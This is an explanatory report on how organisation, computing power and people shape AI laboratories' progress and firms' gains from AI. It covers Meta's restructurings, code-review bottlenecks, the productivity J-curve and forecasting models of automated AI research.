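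That August, Meta planned to split the new organisation into four groups, its fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. One group, TBD Lab, would build the large language models under Wang. In a memo quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, Wang explained that Meta needed to organise around research, products and infrastructure. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs but spared TBD Lab. Wang argued that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more influence, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

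A year later the core group that builds Meta's models had fewer than 200 people, and probably closer to 100. If conversations are the bottleneck, the difference matters, because 200 people form about four times as many pairs as 100. But the group still depends on a much larger staff of engineers elsewhere in Meta (Exame, *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg*, 2026), so its headcount understates the effort behind each model.

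Meta's new Muse models brought the company close to the leaders on some measures. Muse Wonder scored nine points below Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index but beat it on a test of office-style knowledge work. In the last week of November 2026, Muse Wonder tied for third on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. ITHome's weekly ranking of AI models (2026) cautions that such votes measure preference, not ability.

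Reorganisation can explain only part of Meta's progress. Within about a year, Meta also hired new talent, expected to invest $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and rebuilt its models. Most of this was spending on better staff and computing power. Meta also restructured four times in six months, which left each arrangement about six weeks to work and makes it impossible to judge any one of them.

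The new teams did not all last either. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, a prominent researcher, had delayed his departure until Muse was released. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up, as a group, and let them go about four months later. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that Meta blamed different ways of working. Meta gained little lasting capability from hiring that team, although each member may have been as able as Meta had hoped.

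### Developers with unequal computing power

If organisation matters a great deal, some laboratories should perform much better than expected from their computing power. Anthropic looks like such a case. In late October 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 scored one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and led the ranking for coding agents. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025. The estimates include computing power for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

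| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

By the medians, OpenAI had 46 per cent more compute than Anthropic. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of compute, training runs that much larger would put OpenAI only 2.5 points ahead (6.5 × ln 1.46), or about two months of progress at the frontier. The gap may have widened in 2026, when OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly twice Anthropic's rate over the first nine months. But even twice the training compute would give a lead of only 4.5 points, or less than four months. A slightly later release date or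 a few good research decisions could cancel such a lead, so Anthropic's success does not require exceptional organisation.

The gap narrows further if we count only the compute each company keeps for its own work. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and the rest to serve around a billion users. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If we apply these shares to the December estimates, OpenAI had 0.87 million H100 equivalents for its own work and Anthropic had 0.79 million, a difference of about 10 per cent. Giving research a larger share is a form of reorganisation, but Anthropic loses sales because it can't serve some customers.

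Focus could plausibly explain some of Anthropic's lead, because the company has been strongest in coding. Talent could also explain this, as could training data, which developers rarely describe. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic but trailed it for much of 2026, which fits the complaints about slow decisions. However, the estimate of DeepMind's compute is so uncertain that the lab may have had less than Anthropic.

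Larger differences in compute are harder to overcome. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A tenfold gap in training compute corresponds to 15 ECI points, or about a year of progress. A laboratory short of chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, as DeepSeek has done with some success. But richer laboratories can run more experiments, pay researchers more and gain more from algorithms that work best at scale. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

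Poorer laboratories can also copy richer ones. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. Staff also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Luke Metz left OpenAI for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026, and had joined Meta by August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). But rich laboratories also hire from poor ones and read their papers, so these exchanges need not close the gap.

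Training on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation, more clearly helps the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. A threefold saving would be worth 7 of the 15 points. The method works less well for much smaller models. After training on answers from DeepSeek's R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 80 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent.

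Copying between laboratories makes it harder to judge their organisation by comparing their results. If a well-run laboratory finds a better algorithm and its rivals adopt it within months, they all improve, and the comparison no longer shows the benefit of good organisation. A badly run laboratory can also look efficient if it copies methods that others ran the experiments to find.

### Evidence from outside AI

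A trial in Indian weaving plants gives a cleaner estimate of what better organisation can do. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues randomly chose which plants near Mumbai would receive free help from management consultants. In 14 plants, the consultants spent a month on diagnosis and four more helping managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Six control plants received only the diagnosis. The full programme raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. The help would have cost about $250,000 per plant at market prices, and they estimated that it raised yearly profits by about $300,000.

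*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that by 2017 the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used more of them than the control plants and still performed better. Managers often blamed staff turnover and directors' lack of time for the losses. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms. If organisational methods spread just as slowly between AI laboratories, good organisation could give a laboratory a more lasting advantage than a good algorithm.

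Suppose a reorganisation raised a laboratory's research effort by 17 per cent and its algorithms improved in proportion. If algorithms normally add 7.1 ECI points a year, the laboratory would gain another 1.2 points in the first year, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If the effect then faded by 8 per cent a year, the extra gain would total about 3.3 points after three years, compared with 4.5 points from doubling the training compute of a single run.

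The figure for AI is likely to be different. Many of the weaving plants lacked basic routines that a leading laboratory probably has, which would make the gain smaller. The consultants also knew which practices worked in textiles, while nobody has a tested list for AI research. Methods in AI change quickly, so an arrangement that suits this year's models may become outdated much sooner than a maintenance schedule for looms. On the other hand, the gain could be larger because a research director can occasionally make the same equipment a hundred times more productive by choosing a better experiment, which a plant manager can't do with a loom.

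Studies of scientists come closer to laboratory work, though most lack random assignment. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the earlier work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it was not only due to different kinds of people choosing different teams. If citations are a fair guide to useful ideas in AI, this would support using small groups to find new methods and large ones to build the next Gemini.

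*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines what happened when a Paris university had to move its laboratories around while it removed asbestos, which gave scientists limited choice over their neighbours. Laboratories that ended up in the same place became 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Those that were later separated kept collaborating, which suggests that proximity mainly helps people to find each other. If so, Google would gain more by bringing together people who had never worked with each other than by moving leaders who already had.

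Evidence on mergers is less encouraging. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that patenting and research spending fell substantially after European drug companies merged. Those companies had been competitors, and a firm that buys a rival has less reason to compete with it. Brain and DeepMind already had the same owner and still faced OpenAI, so that cause of decline hardly applies to them. Their merger could still have made their best researchers leave or produce less. *The influence of corporate acquisitions on the behaviour of key inventors* (Ernst and Vitt, 2000) found that many of the most productive inventors left or filed far fewer patents after acquisitions. When such people leave a laboratory, they also strengthen whichever rival hires them.

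## What reorganising the firms that use AI changes

A bank or insurer that licenses a model can get more capability from it by changing which work the model does, who checks the results and what staff do with the time they save. AI use has spread much faster than its measured benefits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 70 per cent of software developers reported using AI every day. Yet in a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most executives had noticed no effect on their firms.

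### Why a new machine needs a new layout

The economist Paul David described an earlier delay of this kind in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A nineteenth-century factory typically had one steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, many owners who bought a large electric motor used it to turn the same shafts. They saved some energy, but every machine still had to stand near a shaft. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others. Electric motors took about forty years after the first power stations opened to supply half of factory power. Electricity also became cheaper in that time, so the new layouts don't explain the whole gain.

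A technology and the way people work with it can also be complements, so that changing both adds more than the two changes would add separately. In a hypothetical insurance office, clerks draft 100 settlements a day and managers can approve 100. If a model doubles the clerks' speed, the office still settles only 100 claims a day, and the other drafts pile up. If the office instead doubles its approval capacity by letting senior clerks approve claims, it still has only 100 drafts a day to approve. With both changes, it can settle 200 a day.

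In a 2002 paper, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for this pattern in data on about 300 large American firms. Firms with more computers also tended to give teams more authority and employ more skilled staff, and firms that combined all three tended to be more productive. But the firms chose these practices themselves, and good managers may buy computers and delegate decisions while also running productive firms for other reasons.

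In another 2002 paper, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang estimated that each dollar of computers in a firm went with roughly ten dollars of stock-market value. The computers themselves accounted for only about one of those dollars, so they attributed most of the rest to assets that don't appear in the accounts, such as redesigned processes and trained staff. If so, hardware made up only about a tenth of what firms invested in computing. The ten-dollar estimate is an upper limit if successful firms simply buy more computers. It also measures what investors would pay for the unrecorded assets, which may be more than firms spent on them.

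Economists call such assets *organisational capital*. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues point out in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that national accounts treat much of the spending on this capital as a running cost, although the benefits last for years. Their preliminary estimates of how firms respond to falling AI prices are consistent with an economy that has invested too little in reorganisation.

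### The productivity J-curve

A firm that builds organisational capital can appear to become less productive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained why in their 2021 paper on the *productivity J-curve*, named after a line that dips before it rises. While staff redesign their work, the firm pays their wages but sells less, and statisticians don't count the new processes as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the processes help to produce more goods, but statisticians don't count them as an input either, so measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity.

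Suppose a firm normally sells 100 units a year. It uses a tenth of its staff time for redesign in the first year and a twentieth in the second. The redesign adds 5 units of sales in the second year and 15 in each later year.

| Year | Effort spent on redesign | Sales | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity | Total sales gained or lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
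| 2 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 104 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | 115 | 115 | 113 | +5 |
| 4 | 0 | 115 | 115 | 113 | +20 |

The corrected column counts redesign as output in the year the staff do it. In later years it adds to input an annual charge of 10 per cent for using the result, so in the second year it divides 105 units of output by 101 units of input. A manager who judged the project after one year would see a 10 per cent loss and might cancel it, though it pays for itself during the third year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that correcting for the investment of this kind that accompanies computers and software would put productivity across the American economy in 2017 about 16 per cent above the official figure.

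The initial dip in productivity can also be a real loss. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American factories using large Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gains came later. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests that production was disrupted and the dip wasn't just a statistical error. Older businesses suffered most. The surveys cover industrial uses of AI before today's language models, so the dip may be a different size in office work.

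### A company that doubled its output of code

He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company through such a change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company set no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools.

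He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 per cent. After removing changes that affected everyone in a given month, they put the gain at 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of 14 to 18 per cent, and one of those results was not statistically significant. Both methods, however, tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

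Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, and reached double its earlier level only after about nine months of use. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The same tools raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the code, but by 12 per cent in parts the company had started before 2022, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

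Meanwhile, review became the constraint. The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company turned to AI tools, which reviewed 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 per cent. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, about in line with the growth in reviewers. The number of pull requests that passed without such comments grew fourfold.

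Developers reversed changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would catch a sudden collapse in quality, but they could miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain.

The company also bought much more computing. Monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output rose about 1.7-fold. If the tool caused the whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens, not counting engineers' and reviewers' time. The measured gain therefore combines the effects of inference compute, growing experience and a new way of reviewing code. A company that bought the same tokens but required careful human review of every change would probably have gained less.

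He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, because few companies are so well suited to AI tools. A pull request is also an intermediate product, and customers benefit only if it leads to software they use.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more *commits*, or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software.

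With agents that work alongside a developer, the gains shrank even more clearly from one stage to the next. Developers changed 741 per cent more lines of code, opened 65 per cent more pull requests and released 20 per cent more software. Some of the extra lines may come from wordier code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of CES function that economists apply to AI laboratories. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by:

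growth factor = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the elasticity of the next stage's output with respect to the work it receives. Their estimates are consistent with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between that work and human effort, so the two are strong complements. The table assumes that θ is 0.5 and adds a reorganisation that makes reviewers 20 per cent more productive.

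| Amount of code | Output with the old review process | Output with reviewers 20% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 times | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | 1.51 |

Increasing the firm's code from twice to ten times the original amount adds only about 4 per cent to output. The better review process adds 8 per cent before AI and about 20 per cent once code is plentiful. Under these assumptions, a firm that already has a good coding tool should spend its next dollar on review.

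The formula exaggerates the limit because it holds human effort at each stage fixed. Engineers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. But shifting their work to review is also a reorganisation, and it may require new job descriptions and retraining.

Even after release, software may have few users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Much business software never reaches a public marketplace, so these figures could leave out gains inside firms.

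### Experiments that teach firms to reorganise

Most of this evidence comes from firms and developers who chose when to adopt AI. A randomised experiment can separate the effect of reorganisation from the quality of the firms that attempt it. The closest example is *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), which covers 515 start-ups in a programme run by the business school INSEAD. All of them received advanced models, technical training and credits to pay for AI use. A randomly chosen half also studied cases of companies that had reorganised around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

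In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes case studies that took about an hour a week. One covered a company that let a single product manager release features without an engineering team. Another covered a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments. Start-ups that studied these cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group. They sought 39.5 per cent less outside capital, while their demand for labour did not change.

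Both groups had the same access to AI, so the difference can't come from better models or a larger computing allowance. In this setting, a few hours of teaching brought gains that access alone did not. The total effort was greater than those few hours, because founders also had to carry out the changes.

The revenue figure calls for caution. Only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a few successes may have strongly influenced the figure. The registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of business progress and survival six months after the programme. The paper came out before those six months had passed. The workshops also encouraged founders to build AI into their products,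 so some of the extra revenue may have come from better products rather than better-organised work.

A start-up can change its whole way of working in a weekend, but a large insurer has to retrain staff, connect old computer systems and satisfy regulators. The losses among older factories suggest that this could be expensive. The experiment is good evidence that knowing how to reorganise matters, but a mature company can't use it to forecast its own return.

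Access to advice from a model has had weaker effects. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which researchers gave randomly chosen owners an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and detected no average effect. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), revenue rose by 15 per cent among owners who had already been doing well and fell by 8 per cent among those who had been doing badly. The two experiments used different models in very different businesses, so the contrast is only weak evidence that teaching firms to redesign their work helps more than giving them a tool.

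### Whether better models make redesign unnecessary

A company might reasonably doubt whether to redesign its work around the weaknesses of this year's model. If review is the bottleneck and the next model makes half as many mistakes, the same reviewers could approve twice as much work. Newer agents already handle later stages of production. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, agents that work alone raised the number of commits by 34 per cent but the number of pull requests by 72 per cent, because they can open pull requests themselves.

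People have also given up some review of AI-generated work without reorganising much. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub sample received no review. When pull requests were reviewed, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and people often only gave the agents instructions.

But a public code project can accept risks that a bank or hospital can't. If a lender wrongly rejects an applicant, or a hospital gives the wrong dose, somebody has to take responsibility, and a more accurate model doesn't change who that is. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI research, where people might keep doing work that AI could do, either because adoption is slow or because regulation requires a person to do it.

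Checking AI work can also take longer than checking a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The paper's own study, at its authors' company, found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes still took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval.

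Better models may reduce these costs, but a firm still has to reorganise itself. If a company requires two managers to sign every payment, a better model makes it safer and more profitable to relax that rule, but the managers will keep signing until someone changes it. That person must decide which payments can go through without signatures, how many of those to spot-check and who is responsible for errors.

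### When to wait for the next model

Waiting makes sense if a new model will soon make a redesign obsolete. Suppose a redesign costs F and saves g a month, and a much better model will arrive in T months. There is a probability p that this model makes the redesign unnecessary. Otherwise, a firm that has already reorganised must spend a fraction k of the original cost to adapt, while a firm that waited must pay the full cost. If we ignore interest and assume both firms then do equally well, reorganising now is better when:

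g × T > F × [p + (1 − p) × k]

The left side is what the firm saves before the new model arrives, and the right side is the expected cost of having moved too early. Suppose an insurer pays $600,000 for a redesign that saves $100,000 a month and could later be adapted for 30 per cent of the original cost. If the new model has a one-in-four chance of making the redesign unnecessary, the insurer should go ahead if the model is more than 2.9 months away. If that chance is three in four, the model must be at least five months away. If the savings follow a J-curve and are zero for the first three months, these thresholds rise to about six and eight months, and any initial losses raise them further.

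AI developers release new models every few months, so a firm that always waits for the next one will never reorganise. The relevant date is when a model arrives that is good enough to change the best way to organise the firm. That date is much harder to predict than the next release.

The evidence conflicts on how much a firm loses by waiting to adopt AI. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI, which would make an early start valuable. But the researchers could not separate the effect of experience from improvements in the models, and productive developers may use AI more. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their output stayed fairly flat for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Users of an older tool whose model did not change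 showed no similar rise. This suggests that latecomers could get much of the benefit by using the better model, although the early adopters had also been gaining experience.

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains from AI to firm-specific knowledge that workers acquire by using it, which a rival can't buy with a subscription. This gives firms a reason not to wait too long. A firm that waits can still copy general ideas, as the start-ups did from their case studies, but it has to learn for itself which of its claims or invoices a model handles badly.

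The choice also depends on what the firm plans to change. Clearer responsibility for approvals and a faster way to check results should remain useful with almost any model, and become more valuable as models produce more work. Elaborate software that corrects one model's mistakes may be worthless within a year. The Harvard institute also warns that firms that commit too early to a single AI provider may be tied to one that no longer suits them. An insurer could therefore shorten its approval process now and put off rebuilding its claims system around a particular model.

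## How forecasting models handle computing power, people and organisation

An insurer deciding whether to wait for a better AI model needs to know roughly when one will arrive. Forecasters have built mathematical models of AI research to answer such questions. These models represent computing power in some detail and researchers more roughly. They hardly represent how a laboratory is organised, though one can work out where that would fit.

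### The equation behind the models

Most forecasters start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, which most forecasters measure as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is its increase per year. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ accounts for researchers partly repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 41 per cent. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a laboratory that has doubled its algorithmic efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

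If such a laboratory had been tripling its efficiency every year and then held its research effort constant, its efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the next year, 1.5-fold in the year after and 1.3-fold in the third. To keep tripling its efficiency, it would have to triple its research effort every year too.

A second equation turns efficiency into capability:

capability = f(A × T)

T is training compute, so A × T is effective compute. The growth rates in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imply a gain of about 17 ECI points a year, 10 from compute and 7 from algorithms. This total is slightly more than the best models have achieved.

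Together, the equations imply that spending on a larger training run raises capability directly, while spending on research only makes A grow faster, with each improvement making the next one harder to find.

### What the models assume about people and chips

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 was an early attempt to model AI speeding up its own development. Davidson used the human brain as a guide to how much training compute AI would need to match people at all kinds of mental work. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed that AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Research effort in the framework depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute that runs the AI workers and the compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the framework originally put human-level AI in 2040, but gives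 a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, which show compute growing and algorithms improving faster than expected.

Epoch AI built a similar model of the whole economy, called GATE. In GATE, investment pays for the computing power to train and run AI, which then automates more work. With its median settings, GATE forecasts human-level AI in 2034. An Epoch AI add-on covers how easily workers move between tasks in the labour market, but not how a laboratory is managed.

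In the AI Futures Project's model, research labour consists of coding and *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but the benefit diminishes when there are too few chips to run them. Better taste produces more progress from each experiment, so it remains useful even when chips are scarce. The model treats taste as a property of researchers and AI systems, but in a real laboratory it also depends on organisation, since good judgement is wasted if the people who have it don't decide which experiments to run.

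Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are its builders' guesses. They pushed back their forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because they changed how they model AI's help with research and less because of new evidence. Eli Lifland, one of the builders, adds that a laboratory with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves out this switch, which would be a reorganisation in response to scarce chips.

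METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. If compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032.

Tadepalli objects to measuring all research labour on one scale, because this implies that some large number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its output per unit of compute on those tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses the same two quantities for any field of research and adds the strength of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model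 counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

### How much progress research effort buys

If research effort grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Economists call this ratio the *return to research*, r:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

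The ratio r is especially important if AI does all the research. A more efficient algorithm then lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find further improvements. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate of r | Range |
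|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cost of running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress. But in two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1.

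Their calculation also uses an average λ of 1.40 from the same estimates. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, as if researchers never duplicated any work. More probably, the estimates attribute to researchers gains that came from computing power, which was growing at the same time. Chan and colleagues list this as one reason r may be too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which could bias the result either way.

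Tadepalli's estimate divides annual growth in efficiency (0.92 log units) by annual growth in research staff (0.86). The efficiency figure is very uncertain, as its four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17, or from a 9 per cent improvement each year to a threefold one. Progress accelerated without extra people or chips in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are weak and the input ranges were chosen to span the published estimates.

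### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough to keep progress accelerating if a developer stops adding people and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the slope that converts efficiency into ECI points. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. To pass the threshold, research effort must then rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per ECI point. Anthropic would be at the threshold if its researchers became 15 per cent more productive each time they adopted a model one ECI point better.

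To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. The best models have since improved by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09).

Even the 9 per cent is probably too high. The staff were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. That gain also refers to people's own tasks, while research effort depends on experiments too. If the true gain was twofold, the 9 per cent drops to about 4 per cent. But this percentage is an average over the whole period, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones did.

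The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1. The slope consistent with that progress is about 3.9, which puts the threshold at 12 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain from budgets. Older research suggests that one extra ECI point is worth as much to a laboratory as running about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers equals the elasticity of research effort, multiplying that share by 15 to 30 per cent gives the gain per point. To gain 15 per cent per point, a laboratory would then have to spend at least half its research budget on AI researchers. No developer publishes that share, but the threshold appears further away by this method than it does in the staff survey.

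### Where organisation would enter

None of these models has a separate setting for how well a laboratory organises its work. Chan and colleagues count both better research management and better algorithms as software advances, and their equation does not distinguish between them. It would therefore treat a faster approval process as another discovery produced by research effort.

The simplest way to add organisation is as a multiplier on R. Suppose a reorganisation raises research effort by 17 per cent, the productivity gain in the Indian weaving plants. With λ and β at 1, the growth equation gives an extra 0.7 ECI points in the first year and never more than 1.0 in total, because the laboratory finds the easy ideas sooner and then has to work on harder ones. If progress itself became 17 per cent faster, the first-year gain would be 1.2 points.

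The same correction lowers the first-year gain from doubling experimental compute from 2.5 points to 1.4. Doubling training compute still adds 4.5 points, because capability depends directly on training compute (T).

All these gains are larger if AI systems do research, because a better model then raises research effort again. If each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research effort, the eventual gain from the reorganisation rises from 1.0 to about 2.3 points, though only about 1.8 points come within three years. The feedback multiplies the eventual gain from a larger training run by the same factor of 2.3, so it doesn't favour either option.

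Organisation could also change λ. When teams know what the others are doing, a laboratory wastes less effort on duplicate work, and this matters more as the laboratory grows. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 speeds up progress by 7 per cent when research effort is twice today's level, 26 per cent at ten times and 58 per cent at a hundred times. If effort triples every year and β is 1, the laboratory gains another 0.7 ECI points annually for as long as that growth continues, which is much better than the one-off gain from a multiplier. But it is hard to separate λ from the effects of computing power in the historical data, so a change of 0.1 would be very difficult to detect.

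Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, comes closest to an organisational variable. Earlier models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that a laboratory can use only so many researchers at once, and the limit depends on what he calls *parallelization technology*, its means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work:

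useful research effort = the smaller of R and P

P is the amount of effort the laboratory can coordinate. If it can coordinate 1,000 researchers but employs only 800, better coordination adds nothing. If it then buys AI agents equal to another 5,000 researchers, all further progress depends on raising P. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that automation could reverse this. The standard forecasts still hold if P grows as fast as research effort, but slower growth in P would delay or prevent an explosion in AI progress.

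P includes more than management. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and only faster chips or better simulations can shorten that sequence. Trammell gives no estimate of P for any laboratory and notes that researchers have barely studied it.

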